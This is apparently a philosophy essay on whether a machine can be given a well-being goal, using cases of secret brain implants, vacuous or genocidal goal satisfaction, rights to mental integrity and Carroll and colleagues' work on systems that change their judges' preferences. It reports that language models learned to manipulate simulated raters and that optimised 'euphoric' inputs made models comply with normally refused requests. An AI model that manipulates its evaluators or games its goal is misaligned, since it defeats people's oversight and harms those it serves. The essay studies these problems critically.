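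According to the philosopher Eric Olson's biological view, a person survives as long as the relevant life processes continue. Tom and the man who takes the pill both survive, and so would someone who lost every memory. But Gurba (2023) explains in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Olson and David Shoemaker think this settles little of practical importance. Psychological continuity may be what matters for moral responsibility and for concern about one's own future. Gurba argues instead that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications.

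Other philosophers think survival itself depends on psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memories, intentions and character traits. Tom would almost certainly survive on this view, since he remembers his old life and changed over three years. The pill is a harder case because it changes most of what a man cares about overnight, even if he keeps his memories. But a manufacturer could instead replace his attachments one at a time over twenty years. His psychology would then overlap heavily from each year to the next, and he would still end up changed just as much.

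Thought experiments don't clearly favour either view. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, discusses Bernard Williams's claim that the same case supports bodily continuity when we imagine it from the inside and psychological continuity when we imagine it from the outside. If a scientist tells you that he will wipe your memories and then torture you, you will probably still fear the torture. If he tells you that he will swap two strangers' memories and characters, you may think that the strangers will swap bodies. So a patient and a committee might disagree about whether the patient would survive an operation.

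Jeff McMahan thinks the strength of your present interest in a future good depends partly on how closely your mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. He calls such interests time-relative. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* (2019) describes his case of the Cure, in which you can live happily for five more years as you are, or take a treatment that greatly extends your life but leaves a happy person with none of your memories, personality or values. McMahan stipulates that this person is still you, but thinks you now have little reason to care about the benefits that person will receive.

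One simple formula would multiply the number of years by the well-being in each year and by the degree of connection, on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented numbers, five years at 8 with a connection of 0.9 come to 36, while the Cure's forty years at 9 with a connection of 0.05 come to only 18. You would therefore refuse the Cure, although it offers far more well-being in total. If it offered a hundred years instead, it would come to 45 and you would accept. The discount makes drastic alteration less attractive, but a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

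Which interests exist also depends on what you decide. *Acquired Tastes and Necessary Interests* observes that if you never take the Cure, there are no time-relative interests that taking it would have served. If you do take it, there will be a happy person with a strong interest in his own future and no wish to undo the treatment, but his gratitude is poor evidence that you should have taken it.

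Ordinary judgements about identity won't help much either, because they seem to depend on whether people approve of the change. According to *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"*, Kevin Tobia's central finding is that people may regard someone as the same person after a very large change for the better, but not after a smaller change for the worse. They would probably say that Tom survived. But if they say so because they like the new Tom, their judgement isn't independent evidence that the surgeon benefited him.

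### Killing people to raise the score

If the pill does replace one person with another, well-being scores won't reveal it, because the number of people stays the same and the scores go up. Aliman and Kester offer two counterexamples in which people die outright. They give the machine the goal "make all people flourish", where flourishing means a high level of well-being as psychologists understand it. In one case the machine kills everybody, and in the other it conducts a secret genocide until the few uninformed people left in future generations all flourish.

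The first case is an empty world. "All people flourish" means that no person fails to flourish, which is true if there are no people, just as it is true that all the tigers in an empty cage are asleep. Logicians call this vacuous truth. Adding elements to the definition of flourishing doesn't rule this case out, because there is nobody left to fall short of the definition.

A designer could require that some people exist, but the second case meets that condition. In that case, the machine would keep the killing secret because survivors who knew about it would be terrified and grieving, and would not flourish.

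A designer might instead ask for the highest average. If three people score 8, 4 and 3, the average is 5. If the machine kills the two with the lower scores, the average rises to 8, although the survivor is no better off. Killing anyone below the average raises it, so the machine can go on until only the highest scorers remain. It could also get a high average without killing anyone, by preventing the birth of people likely to have low scores.

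The total gives a different result. In this table, a person flourishes if she scores at least 7.

| Population | Scores | Do all flourish? | Average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8, 4, 3 | No | 5 | 15 |
| Low scorers killed | 8 | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Everyone killed | None | Yes | Undefined | 0 |
| Everyone killed and replaced | 9, 9, 9 | Yes | 9 | 27 |

A machine that maximises the total has a reason to keep the people who score 4 and 3 alive. But this depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 10, no one's score can lower the total. If a life at 5 is neither good nor bad, it may seem more accurate to subtract 5 from each score. The three people then have 3, −1 and −2, which add up to 0, and killing the two people with negative scores raises the total to 3. Butler and Kern had no reason to set a score at which a life becomes worth living, and their questionnaire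 doesn't include one.

Measuring total well-being doesn't rule out replacing people, even if every life counts as positive. In the last row, the machine has killed three people and created three happier ones, so both the total and the average are higher than in the first row. A list of goods can't exclude this either, since the new people may have excellent friendships and meaningful work.

The total can also favour a huge population that is barely doing well. Aliman and Kester compare population A, with about 10 billion people at a very high level of welfare, and population Z, with about 10,000 billion people whose lives are only just acceptable. If each person in A scores 9 and each person in Z scores 0.01 (invented figures), A totals 90 billion and Z totals 100 billion. Parfit called the conclusion that Z is better the Repugnant Conclusion. Gustaf Arrhenius later proved that no ranking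 of populations can meet all of a certain set of ethical requirements, so a designer can't expect to find a formula with no unwelcome results.

One response is to value making existing people happy but not creating additional happy people, a distinction drawn by the philosopher Jan Narveson. A machine could count only the people alive when it starts, and count every year of life it takes from them as a loss, so it would gain nothing by replacing them. But it would have no reason to look after anyone born later, which is a serious fault in a goal meant to last. The goal would also not rule out Tom's implant, because Tom is alive throughout.

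*Identity, Killing, and the Boundaries of Our Existence* explains that McMahan thinks equal respect governs the killing of persons, however strong or weak their interest in their own future. The person who scores 3 therefore has the same protection from being killed as the one who scores 8. This protection limits what anyone may do to her but doesn't add to her score.

Aliman and Kester argue that the problem is that the goal is written from a detached viewpoint. The people who write it are horrified by the genocide, but the goal leaves out their horror because it counts only the well-being of people alive later. Aliman and Kester call this the "perspectival fallacy of utility assignment". They also point out that a present population resembling Z might find it repugnant to aim for A, since getting there could involve a genocide.

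This explains why a world of flourishing survivors can seem monstrous. But making the goal depend on people's present reactions gives the machine a reason to change those reactions. Before asking people what they think, it could give everyone an implant that made genocide seem acceptable. Aliman and Kester want society to keep revising the goal as it learns, which would normally be sensible, but each revision would give the machine another opportunity to influence people's answers.

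### One input, several measures

A defender of PERMA could object that a single device like the implant would rarely improve all five elements, and that each extra element makes a shortcut harder to find. A recent study of language models gives some indirect evidence on whether raising one measure raises the others, which is relevant here whether or not the models feel anything.

*AI Wellbeing*, published in 2026 by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers 56 models. It measures what it calls "functional wellbeing", meaning that the models behave as though some experiences were good or bad for them. Williams (2026) explains the method in *Do bots feel bad?*. The researchers showed a model two transcripts, written as if it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They calculated a score for each conversation from many such choices. They also asked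 for a direct rating from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47, so they agreed only partly. In another test, models could end a conversation by calling a function. They tended to do so more often in low-scoring conversations, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others.

The researchers then produced inputs to maximize the preference score. For images, they started with random noise and adjusted the pixels thousands of times, guided only by the model's choices between pairs of images. The results look like static to people, but models described them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby.

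Three other measures, which the researchers had not optimised for, changed along with the preferences. In *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026), Richard Ren, one of the researchers, says that the images raised the model's rating of its own well-being, made its open-ended answers more positive and made it less likely to end the conversation. The images did not lower the models' scores on standard tests of ability.

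But the inputs had other effects that a well-being score would not measure. Over repeated choices, models came to pick the option with the euphoric input most of the time. When promised more of it, they also became more willing to comply with requests they would normally refuse. In contrived settings, some models chose euphoric text over saving a human life.

The Center for AI Safety takes the fact that the measures move together as evidence that they reflect a single underlying property. Williams is more cautious and thinks preferences, judgements of value or role-play could explain much of the evidence. Either way, the result gives reason to doubt that several measures would act as checks on one another, because if they share a cause, whoever controls it can raise them all.

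*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct example from other researchers. Pushing a model's internal activity along one direction changed the tone of its answers, its confidence, how often it doubted its own reasoning and how often it refused harmless requests. The paper counts agreement among measures as one of three tests for a welfare-like state. The other two are whether the state predicts behaviour in new settings and, if developers have trained a model to change its state, whether that model still differs from the original when both have the same conversation history.

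Agreement among the measures can also be misleading. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* considers training a model so that its internal state during failure resembles its state during success. The model's tone and confidence would improve and it would refuse less, but it might no longer register that it was failing. Ruth had much the same problem when she lost insight into her condition.

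These experiments are only a partial test of a list like PERMA. A model's ratings, tone and choices all come from the same system, so they are more like several answers from one person than like five separate goods. There is little evidence about broader lists. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gave models a well-being scale covering areas including purpose in life and self-acceptance, but their answers were generally inconsistent across different prompts with the same meaning.

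The ability tests also support the defender of PERMA to some extent. Scores on them depend on correct answers, and the images were not reported to improve those scores. Making a model's answers more cheerful with a picture doesn't make its calculations correct, just as making a man cheerful with a current doesn't mend violins. Including real achievement would therefore make the total harder to raise, though it could still rise if achievement stayed the same and everything else increased.

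Tom's surgeon avoided this problem by reducing Tom's fear of people, which affected both his feelings and his achievements. The fear had kept him from friends, work and any sense of purpose, so reducing it improved all three. A therapist who treated the same fear with Tom's agreement would hope for the same result.

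## Adding conditions on how well-being is brought about

The therapist and the surgeon could leave Tom in the same state, so a goal that treats them differently has to depend on how the outcome is brought about as well as on the outcome itself. A designer could forbid certain acts whatever their results, count autonomy as one more good, count the satisfaction people get from fair treatment, or ask people to judge the whole course of events rather than only the outcome.

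The forced lobotomy and Tom's secret implant test whether these approaches forbid enough, and two more invented patients test whether they forbid too much. Nina has a severe psychosis, believes that someone is poisoning her, and refuses both food and medicine. Carl is healthy, has thought about Bostrom's electrodes for a year, and asks a surgeon to implant them and leave the current on. In the table, autonomy and procedural utility (the satisfaction from fair treatment) are extra scores alongside the five elements of PERMA.

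| Approach | Forced lobotomy | Tom's secret implant | Treating Nina against her will | Carl's electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights as limits | Forbids | Forbids | Allows if she can't make the decision herself | Allows but doesn't require |
| Autonomy as one more good | Forbids | Usually allows | Usually allows | Probably forbids |
| Procedural utility | Forbids, mainly because of the outcome | Allows, since he never finds out | Allows if she gains enough | Probably forbids, because of his other scores |
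| Augmented utilitarianism | Forbids if it horrifies people now | Probably forbids | Probably allows | Depends on what other people think |

### Rights over the body and the mind

Suppose an intruder enters your bedroom while you sleep and injects you with a little sterile salt water, which has no effect on you. You are no worse off, but he has still wronged you, and more seriously than if he had only entered the room. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) use this case in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* to introduce the right to bodily integrity, which protects you against significant interference with your body without your consent. The right therefore covers Tom, who gave his surgeon permission only to repair a hernia. In an English case, one judge called this right "the most important of civil rights". A doctor who touches a competent patient without consent, even out of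 kindness, normally acts unlawfully.

A surgeon might be able to avoid violating a right that protected only the body. Transcranial magnetic stimulation changes brain activity with a magnetic field, using magnets that can work from just above the scalp. Douglas and Forsberg imagine a housemate who creeps in at night and uses it to relieve the ache in your leg after a half-marathon. She still seems to wrong you, even though she never touches you. Optogenetics, which controls genetically modified brain cells with light, could eventually allow more extensive changes. Researchers have used it in animals to change fear and to erase and restore memories.

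The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed in 2014 that the law should recognise a right to mental self-determination. This right would leave people free to decide what goes on in their own minds and protect them from severe interference by governments and other people. Their examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant and someone who secretly controls an electrode in another person's brain. Bublitz and Merkel also want severe interventions to be a criminal offence. They find it strange that cutting someone's hair can be a crime when deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't.

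Existing law on mental injury would be little help to Tom. In England, the offence of causing actual bodily harm covers recognisable psychiatric illness but not mere fear, distress or panic. Tom has no illness or distress, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the damage to his body.

Douglas and Forsberg think Bublitz and Merkel move too quickly from the claim that governments obviously shouldn't alter people's minds to the conclusion that people have a right against it. Perhaps governments should refrain only because they would usually do more harm than good. But that reason doesn't apply to Tom, who is better off, so anyone who objects to his implant must appeal to the right or something like it. Douglas and Forsberg offer a better argument, which compares two cases. In one, a kindly barista slips a mild antidepressant into the coffee of a customer who looks low. In the other, the barista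 slips an asthma drug into the coffee of a customer who is wheezing. Both drugs interfere with the body to about the same degree, yet giving the antidepressant seems worse, or wrong in a further way. That suggests a separate duty not to interfere with minds, though Douglas and Forsberg leave open whether the law should recognise a right based on it.

Thomas Douglas has since written a book defending a right against mental interference. In *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), a short article about the book, he suggests that an interference may be worse if it changes an important mental state, such as one that many others depend on or one that the person identifies with. He is unsure whether later effects matter too. If you slip someone a drug that lifts his gloom, and he then develops a passion for model trains, does the new passion make what you did worse? Tom's fear of strangers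 governed almost everything he did, so if later effects count, the surgeon wronged him more by transforming his life than he would have with an implant that barely worked.

In November 2025 UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that interact with the nervous system. It prohibits explicit and implicit coercion to use neurotechnology. It also asks governments to guard against manipulation by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system, which sounds close to Bostrom's electrodes. But it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already includes respect for mental integrity, and some lawyers think the human right to freedom of thought also protects it. Istace, in *Protecting the mental realm*,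 advises them to establish what existing human rights law covers before calling for new rights.

American states have concentrated on brain data. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026), Colorado, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont protect it to some extent. California extended its privacy law to brain data in 2024, and by August 2026 its legislature was considering a bill to restrict what employers can do with it. Privacy laws would not stop a surgeon from changing Tom's brain without recording data from it.

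Nina's case is harder for defenders of rights. The requirement of consent applies to patients with capacity, meaning the ability to understand a decision and make it. Nina refuses food because of a delusion, so she probably lacks capacity, and doctors in many countries could then treat her in her best interests. UNESCO's prohibition on coercion mentions people with mental health conditions, so taken literally it would forbid stimulating her brain against her will, however ill she was. A designer could make an exception for people who lack capacity. But if a machine scores higher the more people it treats, the exception would reward it for classifying many people as lacking capacity, so somebody else would have to make that judgement.

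Carl can consent to an operation that would otherwise be an assault. But it is hard to know which of his decisions to respect, because he has never felt the current before the operation and decides under its influence afterwards, as Portenoy's patient did. A surgeon could switch the current off every few months, wait until Carl's mood had settled, and ask him again. If he still wanted it after a month without it, and could explain what he was giving up, turning it back on would not seem to violate anyone's rights. The surgeon could also refuse to operate in the first place, because Carl's right to consent to an operation does not entitle him to one.

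### Autonomy that other goods can outweigh

A designer could add autonomy to PERMA as a sixth score instead of forbidding anything. Suppose Tom scored 2 on each of the five elements before the implant and scores 8 on each now, but the secret surgery reduced his autonomy score from 10 to 0. His total has still risen from 20 to 40. To reverse the result, the designer would have to give autonomy more than three times the weight of any other element, and even then a more effective implant could raise his total. The example also assumes that Tom has lost autonomy overall, which is doubtful.

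Counting autonomy as a good works better in Nina's case. Her illness controls many of her judgements, so a few weeks of forced treatment could give her years of control over her own life. But the same reasoning can justify overruling healthy people. Carl exercises his autonomy when he asks for electrodes, but he may have little left once they are on. A machine that maximised his autonomy over his lifetime would refuse to operate, and might lock him up to stop him from finding another surgeon. If autonomy is a right, the decision is Carl's, even if he chooses to give up most of his freedom.

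Douglas and Forsberg describe a common argument that people have a right to bodily integrity because it protects their autonomy. The argument requires only that violations tend to reduce autonomy, not that every violation does. That is a good reason to hold fallible, self-interested people to a simple rule, but a weaker reason to hold a machine to it if the machine could reliably identify the exceptions, and Tom's case may be one. A different argument is that people own themselves, or are sovereign over themselves as a state is over its territory. This argument leaves much less room for such exceptions, and Douglas and Forsberg point out that it supports rights over the mind at least as well as rights over the body, because most leading theories of the self give the mind the more central role. Anyone who wants the rule to bind a very well-informed machine probably needs an argument of this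 kind, or good grounds for doubting that the machine is as well informed as it seems.

### The satisfaction of having a say

People can also benefit from how others treat them, whatever the result. The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer call this procedural utility. Frey and Stutzer found that Swiss citizens were more satisfied with their lives in cantons that let them vote directly on more issues. Foreign residents, who live under the same policies but can't vote on them, benefited less from living in those cantons. Benz and Frey found that self-employed people were more satisfied with their work than employees were, even after allowing for differences in pay and hours, apparently because nobody gives them orders.

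These comparisons don't prove that the procedures cause the satisfaction. Foreign residents differ from citizens in other ways, and people who start businesses may differ in temperament from people who don't. But together the comparisons make it likely that having a say is worth something to people beyond the decisions it leads to.

They are less useful as a safeguard, because they concern how satisfied people say they are. Tom doesn't know what the surgeon did, so the secrecy doesn't reduce his satisfaction. Nina may resent her doctors for years, which is a good reason for them to explain what they are doing and offer her what choices they can. But the harm from that resentment could still be small compared with what she gains from treatment. A machine could also produce much of the benefit by consulting people and then ignoring their answers, as long as nobody noticed. If people object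 to a sham consultation even when they would never discover it, they care about the procedure itself as well as the satisfaction it gives them.

### Judging the whole course of events

Aliman and Kester want a machine's goal to reflect that concern. An ordinary utilitarian scores an outcome, U(*s*′). In their augmented utilitarianism, people score a whole transition, U(*s*, *a*, *s*′), from a starting state *s* through an action *a* to an outcome *s*′. People alive now imagine the entire sequence and react to it, and their scores can also depend on who performs the action. Aliman and Kester present this as a way for a society to work out what it should want a machine to do, given whatever it decides to value, and not as a theory of what is right.

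Tom, Luis and Otto have the same PERMA scores because they lead the same lives, but their scores can differ under augmented utilitarianism. For example, using made-up numbers, people might give +40 to the implant that Luis asked for, +20 to Otto's lucky stroke and −30 to the secret operation on Tom. They would also give a very low score to a secret genocide, even if the survivors flourished, because they are horrified by it now.

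But people can only be horrified by a plan they know about. Aliman and Kester accept that nobody can collect scores for every possible future, so any real goal would be an approximation. The machine would have to estimate how people would judge the futures without scores, including those brought about by methods nobody has thought of. Aliman and Kester recommend making the goal public, which helps people notice mistakes in it. A stronger safeguard would be to make the machine show people each plan and wait for their agreement, but then much of the protection would come from requiring consent.

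Horror is also only part of the score. Aliman and Kester keep the utilitarian aim of maximising expected utility, so a large enough benefit could outweigh the horror unless the judges gave some acts an unlimited negative score.

Present people's reactions also include their prejudices. When Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949, many people might have approved of lobotomies for difficult patients in state hospitals. When Heath tried to change B-19's homosexuality, many people still thought of it as an illness. In a society that averaged everyone's scores, a lobotomy patient's score or B-19's would have been one among millions. Aliman and Kester don't specify how to combine the scores of people who disagree, although they cite an international experiment on driverless cars that found substantial cultural differences in moral preferences.

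Carl faces a version of the same problem, because his neighbours help decide what happens to his brain. They might refuse him the operation just because they find wires disgusting. Rights avoid this by making his own consent matter more than anyone else's opinion.

Aliman and Kester recognise that people's judgements are biased. They worry mainly that people are bad at predicting how they would feel in the future, so they propose using virtual and augmented reality to let people experience possible futures before scoring them. This could work well for choosing between two designs for a town square. But a simulation of the electrode would mislead the judge if it left out the pleasure, and would influence her much as a real electrode would if it included it. To experience what a lobotomy is like, she would have to lose some of the judgement that makes her opinion useful.

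The secret genocide is even harder to simulate usefully. The survivors know nothing about it, so an accurate simulation of their lives would be delightful. Aliman and Kester object to goals that count only the well-being of future people, but this method would produce such a goal unless the judges also saw the killing.

Simulations can also change the judges. Aliman and Kester see this partly as an advantage, because immersive technology might make people kinder and more empathetic. But one study they cite found that taking another person's perspective in virtual reality increased empathy for specific people, so whoever designs the simulation has some control over whom the judges sympathize with. A judge who experiences being Tom before the implant and then Tom in his workshop might come to approve of the surgeon, and it would be hard to tell whether the simulation had corrected a bias or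 created one.

### When a system can change its judges

A machine may talk every day to the people who judge it, so it can change them without a simulator. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. A standard model of a machine's decisions contains the possible states of the world, the available actions, their effects, and a single reward function that scores what happens. Carroll and colleagues add θ, a person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide which reward function to use.

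In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. Bob scores the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores 0 and the system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, exposing him for three steps earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him. A forced electrode could produce a similar pattern of scores, with one large penalty for the patient's protests followed by decades of approval. Carroll and colleagues also prove, for a simple model with two states of mind, that if changing the person makes a higher average score possible in the long run, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always change them.

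They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that people would welcome. For example, Bob could hate exercise until he gets fit. So the scores alone can't show whether the influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards the machine for making people easier to please |
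| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in old preferences |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Can't help people improve their preferences, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, provided their preferences change only as they would have without the machine | May leave the machine able to do very little |
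| Myopic | The person's now, with no planning ahead | Makes the machine less capable and can still reward manipulation such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designer considers correct | Requires the designer to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | That of every state of mind the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Augmented utilitarianism is most like the initial objective, because it has present people judge the future. That objective doesn't always protect people from change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A machine that follows his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. If his preferences had locked him into a life he liked, asking him again later wouldn't necessarily help, because he might ask to stay as he was. Aliman and Kester's plan to keep updating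 the goal has the same weakness.

Their approach does have one advantage. Carroll and colleagues say it might help to let people score the change from one set of preferences to another, which their own model can't represent directly. Such a score could include how the change is brought about. Before anyone altered his brain, Tom could say which changes to his character he would accept and how he would want them to happen.

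Advance instructions can conflict with what people want later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and then asks it to help her order fast food. Carl might tell his surgeon to ignore any later request for a stronger current. The case for following his earlier instruction seems stronger than the case for following Alice's, because the current may produce his later request, whereas Alice may just have changed her mind. A machine that considered only their preferences would miss this difference.

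ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The machine may act only if the person would rate the action at least as highly as doing nothing, from every state of mind they could reach. This rules out the forced lobotomy, because the patient objects beforehand. It would also prevent doctors from treating Nina if her objections while deluded count, even if she would be grateful afterwards. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction may often be the only option left, and this could be fatal for someone who refuses to eat.

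Their examples are deliberately simple and involve no real people. But in Micah Carroll's later experiments with Marcus Williams, language models learned to manipulate the simulated users who rated them, which suggests that the problem extends beyond the mathematics.

### Surgery, argument and surroundings

Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. A condition on how well-being is brought about therefore has to allow some ways of changing people and forbid others. One simple rule would require consent for direct changes to the brain but not for persuasion, education or changes to someone's surroundings. The means can matter even when the effect is the same. Douglas and Forsberg point out that spiking someone's drink to make them retch violates their bodily integrity, while telling them a story disgusting enough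 to make them retch does not.

The distinction between direct and indirect changes still doesn't match the moral one very well. A good argument changes the brain too, and hypnotising someone against their will is objectionable even if nobody touches them. Douglas and Forsberg also describe many uncertain cases, such as cafeterias that put healthy food at eye level, computer games that use random rewards to keep people playing, and endless newsfeeds.

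In *Protecting Minds*, Douglas instead thinks the right protects people from some actions that change their mental states through processes insensitive to the reasons for or against the change. A friend's argument that most strangers are kind will make Tom less afraid only if he finds it convincing. The implant would reduce his fear just as much even if most strangers in his town were dangerous. On this account, changing people's brains without their consent is the most obvious violation, but subliminal images and loot boxes (random prizes in computer games) can also violate the right.

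Douglas's account explains well why the implant differs from an argument, but it doesn't settle every case. If a machine helps Tom by opening a choir next door, and he gets to know the singers, finds them friendly, and becomes less afraid, few people would object. But if the machine has paid the singers to pretend to like him, Tom is responding sensibly to false evidence. A rule against bypassing people's reasoning might not cover this, so the designer would also need a rule against deception.

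A machine might manipulate people without deceiving them, by choosing which true things to tell them and when. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (2026), a statement by ethics advisers to the European Commission, warns that systems combining AI with technology for monitoring or influencing the brain could infer hidden mental states, personalise their influence, and adjust it continuously. It adds that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed. A system that detected exactly when Tom was lonely could choose that moment to tell him about the choir, and it is unclear whether that would be manipulation or just helpful timing.

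The way a change is brought about also doesn't determine how it affects a person's judgement afterwards. Small children acquire many habits through repetition and praise before they can understand the reasons for them, and a good education eventually enables them to question those habits. An antipsychotic drug works on Nina whether or not she has good reason to stop believing in the poison, but it may enable her to consider such reasons again. Tom's surgeon can't use this defence, because Tom could have understood the choice and made it himself.
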